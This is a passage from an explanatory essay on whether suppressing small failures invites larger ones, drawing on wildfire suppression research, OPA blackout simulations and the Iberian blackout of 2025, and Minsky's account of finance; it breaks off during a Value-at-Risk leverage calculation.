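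Models with other failure rules give the opposite result. *Multilayer Network Science* (2024) covers the sandpile result but also describes threshold cascades, in which a node changes state once enough of its neighbours have. Coupling widens the range of conditions that allow a network-wide threshold cascade, and two layers that would each be safe in isolation can have one when coupled. Brummitt and colleagues note that risk also rises steadily with coupling in models where nodes in one network need particular nodes in the other to function. In both kinds of model, a failing node does not pass on a fixed amount of load that its neighbour could absorb, so isolation may well be safer for such networks.

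## Wildfire suppression: fuel build-up and the fires that escape

In 1910, a wind-driven fire burned 1.2 million hectares of forest in Idaho and Montana in two days. According to *Examining Historical and Current Mixed-Severity Fire Regimes* (2014), the United States responded with a policy of aggressive suppression, which reduced the number and extent of wildfires over the following decades. Many people now worry that the policy also made forests more prone to unusually severe fires. The 1910 fire came before the policy, so very large fires can occur without a history of suppression.

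In *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways suppression could make fires worse. One is fuel accumulation, in which vegetation that a fire would have burned stays in the forest and makes a later fire burn hotter. This is the stored-load mechanism that the lattice forest with a fire brigade illustrated, and it takes years or decades to have much effect.

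Besides letting fuel build up, suppression has a selection effect called suppression bias. Crews easily put out mild fires but can do little about fires in very dry, windy weather, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme ones. This happens as soon as suppression starts and requires no extra fuel.

If crews stopped fighting fires tomorrow, the bias would disappear at once, because mild fires would count towards the average again. But the extra fuel would remain and could cause additional severe fires.

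### Simulating the same fires with and without crews

Almost every landscape has some suppression, even remote wilderness, and records of firefighting effort mostly cover the larger fires. Kreider and colleagues therefore used a simulation. Each fire works like this:

1. A fire starts on a random day in a 150-day season, with simulated wind and fuel moisture.
2. It spreads as an ellipse across a uniform slope with continuous fuel.
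3. Crews try to put it out. Their chance of success depends on how intense the fire is and how large it has grown by the time they arrive.
4. If it escapes, crews reduce the distance it spreads each day. The reduction shrinks to almost nothing as the fire becomes more intense.

They simulated every fire without suppression, then again in identical weather under four suppression strategies. In three of these, crews suppress mild fire more heavily than intense fire, arriving after one hour (Maximum), two hours (High) or four hours (Moderate). In the fourth, Progressive, crews make no initial attack and later concentrate on the more intense fire, up to the point where suppression no longer works.

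Kreider and colleagues repeated this at 25 levels of dryness with fuel held constant, then at 25 levels of fuel with dryness held constant. Each range represents 240 years of modelled change and required 5 million simulated fires. They measured severity on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3.

| | No suppression | Maximum | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average severity, across dryness levels | – | +0.21 | −0.04 |
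| Change in average severity, across fuel levels | – | +0.22 | −0.03 |
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel accumulates | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Maximum suppression immediately raised average severity as much as 102 years of drying, or 102 years of fuel accumulation, would have without suppression. It also more than doubled the proportion of each wildfire that burned at high severity. The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% when nobody fought the fires.

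Suppression lowered the total burned area in this model while raising average severity. The results therefore support the severity reading and the share reading. They could not support the frequency reading, because suppression in the model multiplies the distance a fire would have spread by a fraction, so no fire can end up larger than it would have been without crews. Average severity rises even within a single fire, because crews stop the parts that burn gently.

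A century of extra fuel would make the fires themselves more severe, whereas the equivalent suppression bias raises average severity by leaving fewer mild fires. Kreider and colleagues write that suppression is "bringing a more severe future to the present", which is true of the average fire but not of the amount of severe fire. Their figure of 102 years assumes one rate of fuel accumulation for the western United States. In a forest where fuel accumulates twice as fast, the figure would be 51 years.

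The doubling times are also easy to misread. Suppose that fires burn 1,000 hectares a year without suppression and 10 with it, and a drier climate raises these figures to 1,200 and 20. The area burned with suppression has doubled, while the area burned without it has grown by a fifth, but crews still prevent over 98% of the burning. The faster growth does matter to people who plan from recent experience, because a town used to 10 hectares a year has to adjust to 20.

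The model leaves out fuel build-up from earlier suppression because no simulated fire affects any other. Kreider and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative. The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's *Fire suppression biases fires to be more extreme* (2026), a brief that Kreider wrote for fire managers, connects fuel build-up to the fires that escape: as fuel accumulates, more fires become too intense for crews to stop. That could eventually support the view that suppression makes large fires more frequent, but the simulation doesn't test this connection.

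The finding that suppression increases large fires' share of burned area also depends on crews being unable to stop the most intense fires. In a simulation of a Mediterranean landscape, *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013) found that strong active firefighting reduced burned area by up to about 89%. Large fires accounted for 82–85% of the burned area without suppression and a smaller share with it.

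### How real fires escape

Real fires fit the main assumptions of suppression bias fairly well. In United States records, 97–99% of fires stay below 121 hectares, and 1% of fires account for 98% of the burned area. *Faster, bigger, more severe* (Coop, Balik and colleagues, 2026) measured the daily spread of 3,499 fires in the conifer forests of Canada and the western United States, counting each day of each fire as one event. The fastest 1% of events burned 17% of the total conifer area, and 42% of the area they burned was at high severity. The slowest half burned 10% of the total, with 25% of that at high severity. So if crews mainly stop slow fires, the fires they don't stop will be more severe on average.

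Crews mainly stop slow fires. Carter, Balch and colleagues (2026), in *Fire lines adjacent to aspen are unlikely to hold*, studied 4,295 fire lines, strips that crews clear to stop a fire from spreading, at 36 fires in and around the southern Rocky Mountains. The fire's growth rate that day was the best predictor of whether a line would hold. Lines held 82% of the time in fires up to 40,500 hectares, but by their counts, only 57% held in the four larger fires, which made up 84% of the burned area. Some of that difference is circular, because a fire becomes large when lines fail.

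*Climate change has increased the odds of extreme regional forest fire years* (2025) found that extreme fire years in most of the world's forests usually coincide with statistically rare fire weather. A changing climate could therefore increase the number of severe fires even if fuel and firefighting stayed the same.

### Fuel in dry forests

Suppression adds the most fuel where frequent fires used to remove it. In dry forests of ponderosa pine and mixed conifers, fires once burned along the ground every few years. They removed dead wood and killed small trees, but the large trees survived because of their thick bark and high branches. Without these fires, young trees fill the gaps and dead wood builds up, so the next fire is more likely to kill the large trees too.

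Wion, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries*, used fire scars on 1,240 trees at 110 sites to trace this change in the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico. From 1508 to 1899, the median gap between fires that scarred at least 10% of the sites was three years, and the longest was 12. The next such fire after 1899 came 78 years later. Since 1995, high-severity fires, which kill most or all of the trees, have burned about 61,100 hectares, a quarter of the landscape. The Las Conchas fire of 2011 accounts for 43,500 of those hectares. Before 1900, patches of high-severity fire were generally smaller than 300 hectares.

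This is much better evidence for the frequency reading than the simulation is, because it concerns the actual amount of severe fire. But firefighting was only one of the causes. The last large fire year was 1899, eleven years before the federal policy began. A railway had reached New Mexico in 1879, and the millions of sheep and cattle that followed ate the grass that used to carry fires. Settlers had also ended much of the burning by Indigenous people. Suppression then kept fire out for most of the twentieth century, while loggers removed many of the fire-resistant trees. More recently, the region has had a prolonged drought. The Jemez record supports the view that removing frequent small fires leads to severe ones, but it doesn't show how much of the damage suppression caused.

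The scars also come only from trees that survived, so the record could underrepresent severe fires. Wion and colleagues tested this by placing patches of modern severe fire at random on the map. No arrangement spared all the sites, and an average of 38% of them burned in any 30-year period. They estimated that the probability of the scar record surviving such fires was effectively zero.

That seems too strong, because researchers can only sample places where old scarred wood survives. If severe fire had always burned a random quarter of the landscape every 30 years, about 2% would have escaped it for 400 years, and the sampled sites cover so little land that they could all lie in that 2%. But the sites are spread widely across the mountains, and charcoal in sediments, which doesn't depend on surviving trees, also records centuries of surface fires. The conclusion is probably right even if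 the probability is overstated.

Trends in other dry forests are less clear. *Are High-Severity Fires Burning at Much Higher Rates Recently than Historically* (2015) reviewed earlier studies and found increases in severe fire in the southern Rockies and parts of the Southwest, but not in the northern Rockies or the dry forests of the eastern Cascades. Results for the Sierra Nevada conflicted. The reviewed studies predate the large fires of the past decade, so they are weak evidence about current rates. Direct evidence about suppression is also limited. *Novel wildfire regimes under climate change and human activity* (2025) describes long-term monitoring of its effects as still rare and the results as undetermined.

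### Less fire, but more severe fire

The fires of past centuries in the Jemez were extensive but mild. In 1748, fires scarred 68% of the recording sites there. Whether suppression makes large fires more likely therefore depends on whether "large" refers to area or severity.

Parks and colleagues (2025), in *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests*, compared fires from 1984 to 2022 with those before 1880 at more than 1,800 fire-scar sites. They found that fires still burn less than they used to across a range of forest types, despite recent increases. In 2020, a record year by modern standards, 6% of the sites burned, which equals the historical average. In 1748, 29% burned. They also point to abundant evidence that the severity of recent fires is unprecedented in many ecosystems and is causing forest loss.

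Years with a large burned area are no more common than they were before 1880, but years in which fire kills a large area of forest have become more common in places like the Jemez. Large failures can therefore be more frequent in a forest when measured by severity but not when measured by burned area. The fire deficit also suggests that many forests still hold fuel that earlier fires would have removed, and this fuel may continue to feed severe fires for a long time.

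Mild fires in a dry forest also differ from small blackouts because they benefit the forest by thinning it. In the worked example at the start, engineers avoided some damage each time they prevented a small failure. Preventing a mild fire may avoid very little damage, and it also prevents the thinning.

### Forests where fires were always severe

Suppression has much less effect on fuel where fires were always rare and severe, as in high spruce and fir forests. Wion and colleagues estimate that the Jemez missed about 20 large fire years between 1900 and 1976. Over the same period, a forest that burns once every 200 years would have missed less than one on average. Its fuel would be close to normal, and so would a fire that killed most of the trees. Many of its species recover from such fires. Lodgepole pine, for example, has cones that open in the heat and release their seeds.

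Suppression can still change where the fuel is. *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities* (2020) studied the forests of northern Canada, which naturally burn in severe fires. For 74% of communities, no more than 10% of the nearby forest had burned in the previous 30 years. In most of the regions studied, a smaller share of the forest had burned near communities than in the forest as a whole. The total amount of fuel in a forest may therefore be normal while the forest near towns, where crews have most reason to stop fires, is unusually old.

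### The southern California dispute

Chaparral is the dense shrubland that covers many hills in southern California. Its fires usually kill everything above ground, and the shrubs then grow back. In 1983, Richard Minnich argued that suppression had made these fires larger. To support this, he compared southern California with Baja California, across the Mexican border, where crews did much less to stop fires.

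Using satellite images from 1972 to 1980, Minnich found that about 8% of the shrubland burned on each side of the US-Mexico border, but Mexico had twice as many fires and its average fire was smaller (California Fire Science Consortium, *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Baja California*, 2011). Similarly, if a controller prevents small events in the sandpile, the same amount of load leaves in fewer, larger ones. Minnich argues that frequent small fires leave a mosaic of young patches that later fires can't easily cross, while suppression lets these patches grow into continuous old brush.

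In *Reexamining fire suppression impacts on brushland fire regimes*, Keeley, Fotheringham and Morais (1999) tested this explanation against fire records from nine California counties. Most of the records went back to at least 1910.

| Expected if suppression had enlarged the fires | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Fewer fires | The number of fires per decade rose |
| Larger fires | Average size rose in no county and fell in four |
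| Large fires burn mainly old brush | In the Santa Monica Mountains, brush aged 11 to 20 years made up 38% of the area burned in large fires, more than any older class |
| More burning in autumn | September remained the peak month |

The burned area did not significantly decline in any county either. The largest 10% of fires accounted for 75% of the burned area up to 1950 and 79% afterward. Keeley and colleagues found that average fire size declined, partly because people were starting more small fires and agencies were recording more of them. The decline disappeared when the researchers counted only fires above 1,000 hectares, and no county had an increase.

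They attribute the large fires to wind. In autumn, hot, dry winds blow towards the coast, sometimes at more than 100 kilometres an hour, and drive fire through brush of any age. People start most of the fires in these counties, and lightning causes less than 5%, so the number of fires has grown with the population. Suppression roughly offsets the extra ignitions, which is why it hasn't produced the long fire-free periods seen in the dry forests.

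The county records are strong evidence that fires did not become larger, but weaker evidence about what successful suppression would do, because suppression never reduced the total amount of burning and fuel had little chance to accumulate. The ages of the brush are more relevant to that question. They show that young brush doesn't reliably stop a large fire, but age could still matter, and judging that requires knowing how much brush of each age there was to burn. *Fire suppression impacts on postfire recovery of Sierra Nevada chaparral shrublands* provides some of the missing evidence. It found that in chaparral that had not burned for more than a century, the effects of fire severity were indistinguishable from those in younger stands.

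Minnich's comparison covers only nine years, and Keeley and colleagues say that he never demonstrated a statistical difference. Two thirds of the burned area north of the border burned after 1 September, compared with about a fifth in Mexico. This may be because the California side is more exposed to autumn winds, which could explain its larger fires without suppression. But suppression could also produce the seasonal difference, if crews put out most summer fires and only the wind-driven autumn ones escaped. The steady September peak in the county records counts against the second explanation, though not decisively.

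The two sides didn't reach agreement. Keeley and Fotheringham (2001), in *Historic fire regime in southern California shrublands*, concluded that nobody could say for certain that suppression caused the differences across the border. Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno (2009), in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes in southern California*, still advised Mexico to maintain its mosaic because it resists extensive fires. Keeley's side has the better evidence, mainly because the county records cover most of a century and let researchers compare each place with its own past. The disagreement doesn't extend to dry forests, where Keeley and colleagues accept that fire exclusion has led to a hazardous build-up of fuel.

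### Prescribed burning and managed wildfire

If mild fires keep fuel low, managers can bring them back in two ways. In prescribed burning, crews light a fire in weather they have chosen. In managed wildfire, they let a fire that started by itself burn under supervision while conditions are mild. Both resemble triggering small cascades in the sandpile model, which made very large cascades rarer.

The Progressive strategy modelled by Kreider and colleagues roughly represents managed wildfire. Under this strategy, the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity was on average 15–17% lower than with no suppression. The drop in average severity was equivalent to avoiding 14 to 17 years of fuel accumulation or drying. Maximum suppression had a much larger effect, so most of the benefit of switching from Maximum to Progressive suppression would come from ending the bias.

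Part of that benefit is just the selection effect in reverse, so a better test is whether the area of severe fire falls in later years. The simulation can't show this because its fires don't reduce the fuel for later fires, although reducing fuel is one of the main reasons to let fires burn.

Evidence from real forests is encouraging but indirect. Kreider and colleagues cite studies of protected areas, where crews usually suppress fewer fires. These studies found that fires there were less severe and varied more in severity, though protected areas may differ from other forests in other ways. The long record of mild fires in the Jemez, many of them lit by Indigenous people, suggests that frequent burning can keep a dry forest stable for centuries.

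Coop and colleagues note that recent burns limit the spread of later fires, but that a relatively small worsening of the weather can overcome this effect. The Las Conchas fire burned through the areas of at least three fires from the previous 15 years. Those earlier fires were not all mild, so Las Conchas is a poor test of prescribed burning, but managers probably can't burn a forest once and consider it safe.

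Prescribed fires can also escape. The Hermit's Peak fire of 2022 grew from burns the US Forest Service lit in New Mexico. It reached 138,000 hectares, nearly a third of the total area burned in the 36 fires that Carter and colleagues studied, and about half the fire lines it met failed. One disaster isn't enough to estimate how often prescribed fires escape, and a fair assessment would have to count the prescribed fires that went to plan and the severe fires they prevented. But it does show a difficulty with reversing suppression, because a manager who lights a fire in a forest that has missed decades of fires is lighting it where fuel has built up and the fire can spread widely.

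Kreider and colleagues expect that letting more mild fires burn would expose people to low levels of smoke more often, although it could reduce the heavy smoke from severe fires. They also expect fewer opportunities for managed wildfire as the climate dries and people build more houses in fire-prone places.

Mild fire may not do everything a natural fire does, either. Giant sequoias depend on fire to reproduce effectively, and Hanson (2026), in *Is Wildfire Suppression in Giant Sequoia Groves a Problem*, questions the assumption that seedlings abundant after a prescribed fire will still be abundant years later.

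In chaparral, burning large areas in rotation would probably do little to stop wind-driven fires, since these also pass through young brush. It could also do harm, because fires there are already so frequent that non-native grasses often replace the shrubs. Keeley and colleagues instead recommend that managers leave most of the chaparral alone and reduce fuel intensively in strategic places, especially where it borders houses.

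## Power grids: how spare capacity is used up after small blackouts are prevented

Between blackouts, a grid loses spare capacity as demand grows, but it stores very little energy and so accumulates nothing like the fuel in a forest. The flow on each transmission line gets closer to the line's limit, and the failure of one line becomes more likely to overload others. Blackouts slow this loss, because utilities tend to strengthen the lines that failed. If operators prevent the small blackouts, some of that strengthening may never happen.

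### The OPA model

Most of the theory about this comes from a simulation called OPA, after the institutions that built it (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska). It has a fast part and a slow part. The fast part simulates cascades, which in a real grid can take minutes:

1. Each line has a small chance of failing by accident.
2. The program decides how much each power station should generate, keeping the flow on every line within its limit. If it can't supply everyone, it cuts off some demand.
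3. A line running at or near its limit counts as overloaded, and fails with a fixed probability.
4. If any line fails, the program returns to step 2. It stops when no more lines fail.
5. If the demand it cut off exceeds a small threshold, the event counts as a blackout.

In the slow part, which covers years, demand grows by 1.8% a year, and utilities add generating capacity when reserves fall too low. After a blackout, they also raise the limits of the lines that failed.

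When a grid has plenty of margin, blackouts are rare, so few lines are upgraded and growing demand uses up the margin. When little margin is left, frequent blackouts lead to many upgrades, which restore some of it. The grid therefore settles close to its limit without anyone intending it, which is why OPA's developers see it as an example of self-organized criticality (SOC).

If lines are upgraded only when they fail in blackouts, demand growth roughly determines how many must fail each year. In *Does size matter?*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2014) used an upgrade that raises a line's limit by 7%, a value they estimated from US data. Demand growth of 1.8% a year uses up that 7% in about 3.8 years. If flows grow in line with demand, a grid of 200 lines needs about 53 upgrades a year to keep its margin constant, so about 53 lines a year have to fail, whatever the operators do. OPA can reroute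 power, so its results won't match this calculation exactly. But the constraint resembles the one in the sandpile, where a controller could change how topplings were grouped into cascades but not their total number.

### Blocking the short cascades

Grid engineers are better at stopping short cascades than long ones. Morgan, Dobson and colleagues (2011) write in *Extreme Events Phase 2*, a report for the California Energy Commission, that much is known about avoiding the first few failures, but there is no established method for directly analysing the risk of the long chains that follow.

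Newman, Carreras and colleagues used OPA, a computer model of blackouts, to test what happens when operators get very good at preventing small failures. On a network of 118 nodes, they added a rule that no overloaded line could fail until more than 10 lines were overloaded. Blackouts with 1 to 10 line outages fell by 40%, but those with either no line outages or more than 10 rose by 110%, so the total number of blackouts fell by only 15%.

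These three percentages are enough to work out the proportions:

| Line outages in the blackout | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 83 | 50 |
| None, or more than 10 | 17 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

For every 100 blackouts that used to happen, the rule prevents 33 in the first group and adds 18 in the second. It does more harm than good if the added blackouts cost, on average, more than about 1.8 times as much as the prevented ones.

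However, the second group combines long cascades with blackouts that have no line outages. In a blackout with no line outages, the grid can't deliver enough power even though every line is working, and the amount of demand cut off may be small. We therefore can't tell from the 110% figure how much of the increase came from long cascades.

In a version of the model that allowed no failures until more than 30 lines were overloaded, blackouts declined immediately. But lines that would have failed and been upgraded stayed in service with their old limits. Average line loading therefore rose as demand grew, and very large blackouts appeared only years later.

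In OPA, the grid loses margin because upgrades stop, not because anyone responds to the quiet years by running it harder. Demand grows at the same rate with or without the rule. Utilities in the model learn which lines need more capacity only from blackouts, so preventing blackouts also removes that information. Failures had a similar role in the network that Lin and colleagues modelled, where they led to repairs in the largest weak clusters.

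### Why the upgrade rule matters

The harm depends heavily on which lines utilities upgrade. In 2003, the same group reported that the rule did less harm when utilities upgraded all the overloaded lines rather than just the ones that failed. The calculation above suggests that this is because the grid still needs about 53 upgrades a year, but utilities can make some of them before a line fails.

Some later versions of OPA use this broader rule. *Resilience and performance of the power grid with high penetration of renewable energy sources* (2020), for example, raises the limit of every line that was overloaded or failed during a blackout. The experiment that seems most alarming therefore relies on an assumption that later work with the model has partly abandoned.

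Real utilities also plan upgrades before blackouts happen. They forecast demand and generally follow the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep operating safely if any single line fails. A utility that checked this every year and made the required upgrades would replace much of the margin that demand growth uses up. The OPA result is a better guide if planners need a blackout to get money for a new line, or if the criterion doesn't cover the combinations of failures that start large cascades. The result also depends on demand growing or flows shifting towards lines that lack capacity, because otherwise preventing a small blackout doesn't use up any margin.

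### Other ways of preventing blackouts

Newman, Carreras and colleagues tried two other measures. Carreras later worked with another group on a third.

| Measure in OPA | Result |
|---|---|
| Overloaded lines are less likely to fail | Fewer large blackouts, more small ones |
| Larger generation reserves | Fewer blackouts, but bigger ones |
| Devices postpone sudden demand at busy times | Fewer blackouts, and no increase in the probability of large ones |

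The first measure has the opposite effect to the 10-line rule, probably because it acts on every step of a cascade. If each failure has a 50% chance of causing another and better equipment cuts this to 40%, a chain of ten further failures becomes about nine times less likely, while a single further failure becomes only a fifth less likely. But lines that fail less often get fewer upgrades, so the grid would run closer to its limits and more small blackouts could start.

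The effect of larger generation reserves is harder to judge. They may simply prevent the mild blackouts caused by power shortages and leave those caused by cascading line failures. Blackouts could then be rarer and bigger on average even if large ones were no more frequent than before. Ruling this out would require a count of large blackouts per year.

The third measure is the clearest counterexample. In *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power system blackouts*, Carreras, Tchawou Tchuisseu and colleagues (2020) added short random bursts of demand to a simulated grid of 400 nodes. The bursts caused extra blackouts, which led to extra upgrades that lowered the average line loading. They therefore describe blackouts as a way for the grid to release stress.

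They then allowed devices to postpone these bursts when total demand was high and make up for them when it was low. For moderate bursts, blackouts became about as rare as they had been before the bursts, or slightly rarer. The average line loading also returned to its earlier level, so the grid lost the margin it had gained from the extra blackouts. Large blackouts still didn't become more likely. The average blackout size rose slightly, but only because of medium-sized blackouts.

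Carreras and colleagues attribute this to the timing of demand, which the control moved to hours when the grid had spare capacity. The 10-line rule, by contrast, stopped lines from failing without reducing the demand on them. With larger bursts, blackouts were still rarer with demand control than without it, but more common than they had been originally.

### Comparing the model with the western grid

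OPA has had more testing against real blackouts than the sandpile models. According to *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015), researchers first validated it on a model of the western North American grid with 1,553 buses, using parameters derived from that grid's data. Carreras, Reynolds-Barredo and colleagues (2019), in *Validating the OPA cascading blackout model on a 19402 bus transmission network*, extended the comparison to larger models of the same grid. They compared OPA with the historical record in three ways:

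- the sizes of blackouts, as a share of total demand
- the number of lines that fail in each blackout
- the average number of further outages that each outage causes, at successive steps of a cascade

On networks of 1,553 and 2,504 buses, OPA matched the data well on all three. On the full network of 19,402 buses, it matched the data very poorly. In the full network, 56% of lines are branching lines at the edges of the grid that connect customers by a single route, compared with 11% in the smallest network. If one of these lines fails, everyone beyond it loses power, so in OPA the failure always leads to an upgrade. The researchers cut the probability of failure when overloaded to a tenth of its original value for these lines alone, and the results matched the data again.

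The researchers give a reasonable physical explanation for this change, but they chose its size to make the output fit the data. They had also chosen the original parameters partly by fit, and several combinations matched the data reasonably well. The probability that an overloaded line fails strongly affects how far cascades spread, but nobody can measure it directly. The line-outage data came from a single utility, which the researchers had to assume was representative of the whole western grid.

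So a good match makes OPA a plausible description of the western grid as it is, but is much weaker evidence of what would happen under a new policy. Noël and colleagues pointed out this difficulty with control in general. The prediction for the 10-line rule is about how the grid would change over many years, and the validation didn't compare that prediction with a real grid before and after such a policy. A better test would follow the lines on which operators had prevented failures and check whether those lines later ran closer to their limits than similar ones.

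### Whether real grids are critical

Researchers disagree about whether real grids are near criticality. *Evolving Powergrids in Self-Organized Criticality* (2016) uses a simple model of an evolving grid to argue for a connection between power grids and criticality. It relates the model to sandpiles, earthquakes and real blackout data, and gets similar results on the layout of a standard 118-bus test grid. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) accepts that models of this kind produce the right sort of behaviour, but says there is too little statistical evidence that real power networks organise themselves in this way.

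Models with growing demand and grid upgrades don't always produce a power law in blackout sizes. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model* (2020) describes earlier simulations in which utilities either upgraded the grid to satisfy the N-1 criterion or strengthened the lines involved in the latest cascade. In the long run, blackout sizes settled into an exponential distribution. This is a problem for the SOC explanation, because OPA uses a rule similar to strengthening the lines involved in the latest cascade.

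The results also depend on the size of the simulated grid. In *Does size matter?*, separate networks of 100 nodes had an essentially exponential tail. A power law began to appear at 800 nodes and was clear at 1,600, though the larger networks also had fewer blackouts overall. The 10-line experiment used only 118 nodes. Its network and parameters differed from these, but its percentages still may not apply to a grid with thousands of nodes.

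Suppressing small blackouts can reduce spare capacity wherever demand keeps growing and failures prompt the upgrades, even if the grid isn't exactly critical. Criticality affects how bad the result is, because the largest blackouts remain extremely rare if the tail of the blackout size distribution is exponential, but not if it is a power law.

### Trends in small and large blackouts

If suppression had changed the American grid in the way the 10-line rule changed OPA, small blackouts should have become rarer and large ones more common. Hines and colleagues found that large blackouts did not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, which bears only on the second half of this prediction.

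The other half is difficult to check, because the national record leaves out most small blackouts. As Carreras and colleagues explain in the validation study, utilities have to report an event if it meets one of several criteria, such as:

- an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 megawatts for more than 15 minutes
- the deliberate disconnection of at least 100 megawatts in an emergency
- a loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more

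An operator could prevent hundreds of smaller failures without any visible change in this record.

Counting blackouts above a fixed threshold in megawatts can also produce an upward trend in large blackouts that has nothing to do with suppression. If demand grows by 1.8% a year for 22 years, it ends up about 48% higher. Suppose every blackout grows in proportion, so that each still affects the same share of customers. Among the larger blackouts in the western data, the number above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so the number above a fixed threshold would also rise by about 48%. Measuring blackouts as a share of demand avoids this problem, and the validation study measured its simulated blackouts this way.

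### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind. An expert panel concluded that many factors had combined to make voltage rise rapidly and power stations disconnect in a cascade.

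The cascade involved reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering energy to customers. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. If the voltage gets too high, protective relays disconnect a power station. If that station was absorbing reactive power, its loss raises the voltage further, and other stations may disconnect too.

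Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, use the panel's figures to reconstruct how this happened. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. The plants had to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they also absorbed less of it, by about 100 megavars in Albustami and Taha's estimate. Shortly after 12:32:57, a group of generators near Granada disconnected. They had been producing 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 megavars. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing for journalists, lists further losses of 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 megawatts a second later. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected.

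OPA doesn't represent this mechanism. It uses a simplified calculation called the DC approximation, which leaves out reactive power and treats voltage as constant. Some of the conditions that make a grid safer in OPA made it more dangerous in Spain:

| | In OPA | In the Iberian blackout |
|---|---|---|
| What fails | Overloaded lines | Power stations exposed to high voltage |
| How the cascade spreads | Power shifts to other lines | The grid loses equipment that was absorbing reactive power |
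| Lightly loaded lines | Leave more margin | Raise the voltage |
| Cutting off demand | Relieves the lines | Can raise the voltage further |

The sign reverses because a lightly loaded line can supply more reactive power than it absorbs. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, from the UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC), notes that high voltages are most common when the transmission network is lightly loaded, as it often is on sunny days when local solar power meets much of the demand. Automatic systems cut off demand in Spain and Portugal, but ENTSO-E says they could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. They may have helped raise the voltage by further reducing the load on the lines, according to Enlit World's account of the Spanish government's report. A control room that relied on line loading to measure its margin would therefore have had little warning.

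The blackout may still illustrate the broader claim, because operators had just suppressed a smaller problem. Power and voltage had oscillated twice in the half hour before it. Operators responded by connecting more lines, reducing exports to France and changing how a high-voltage link between the two countries operated. According to the investigation, quoted in T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, these measures worked, but "their nature led to an increase in voltage in the Iberian power system". Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations. Power Magazine reports that operators didn't have time to switch the reactors back on manually.

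Protecting the grid against one kind of disturbance left it more exposed to another within minutes, which is closer to a design trade-off than to the loss of margin over years in OPA. But this is weak evidence that suppression caused the blackout, because the voltage was still within the permitted range after the operators acted, and nobody knows what the oscillations would have done if left alone. The panel's simplified diagram of causes also includes generators that failed to control voltage effectively, but not a history of prevented small blackouts.

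Spain's rules already left little margin between the permitted operating voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Power Magazine reports that the 400-kilovolt network could operate at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 elsewhere in Europe, while generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The operators' measurements could also be misleading, because relays often measure voltage inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it can be too high even if the transmission network looks normal. When the Granada generators disconnected, the transmission voltage there was only 417.9 kilovolts.

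Albustami and Taha propose monitoring this margin directly. Their method estimates the voltage at each relay after a possible event, such as the loss of one power station, and predicts which other stations would disconnect. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-bus system that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that caused a further disconnection before slower controls could respond. Operators elsewhere may also need such a tool, since Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that another ENTSO-E investigation had found that overvoltage caused a blackout in North Macedonia.

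## Finance: how calm periods lead to higher borrowing

The margin of a bank or fund is its capital, the amount it can lose before it owes more than it owns. After a long run without losses, owners and lenders tend to accept less capital for each dollar of assets. Their own decisions reduce the margin, whereas the simulated power grids lost margin because upgrades stopped.

If suppressing small failures produces calm periods, it could therefore make financial crises more frequent. But calm periods also occur without any policy, and most of the theory and evidence doesn't depend on what caused them.

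### Minsky's three kinds of finance

Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorts borrowers by how much of their debt payments they can cover from income:

- Hedge borrowers can pay both the interest and the principal as it falls due.
- Speculative borrowers can pay the interest but not the principal, so they need new loans to replace the old ones.
- Ponzi borrowers can't even pay the interest, so they have to borrow more or sell assets.

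Suppose a company earns 100 a year and owes 1,600 at 5%, so its interest is 80. If it has to repay 10 of principal this year, its earnings cover both payments and it is a hedge borrower. If it has to repay 200, its earnings cover only the interest and it is a speculative borrower. If interest rates then rise to 7%, its interest rises to 112 once it refinances the debt. Its earnings no longer cover even the interest, so it is now a Ponzi borrower, although its business hasn't changed. Minsky expects this to happen widely when the authorities tighten credit to fight inflation in an economy with many speculative borrowers. Borrowers short of cash then have to sell assets, which can make asset prices collapse.

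Minsky's central claim is that long prosperity moves an economy from mostly hedge finance towards speculative and Ponzi finance. Firms borrow and bankers lend based on expected profits. In his account, total profits equal investment plus the government deficit, so while firms keep investing, profits continue and borrowers can pay their debts. Risky loans then build up a good repayment record, partly because lending has continued. Bankers also make money by inventing new kinds of debt.

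In his essay, he asserts this shift more than he derives it, and his classification isn't always easy to apply. For example, banks usually depend on renewing their short-term debts, which fits the definition of speculative units, but he lists them as typical hedge units. Later models work out the steps in this shift more exactly.

### How a risk limit doubles borrowing

Many banks and funds limit their borrowing by Value-at-Risk, an estimate of how much they could lose with a given small probability. Suppose a fund must hold enough capital to cover a monthly loss of 2.33 standard deviations. If returns follow a normal distribution, a larger loss happens in 1% of months. With a monthly volatility of σ, the fund's maximum leverage (its assets divided by its capital) is

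1/(2.33σ)

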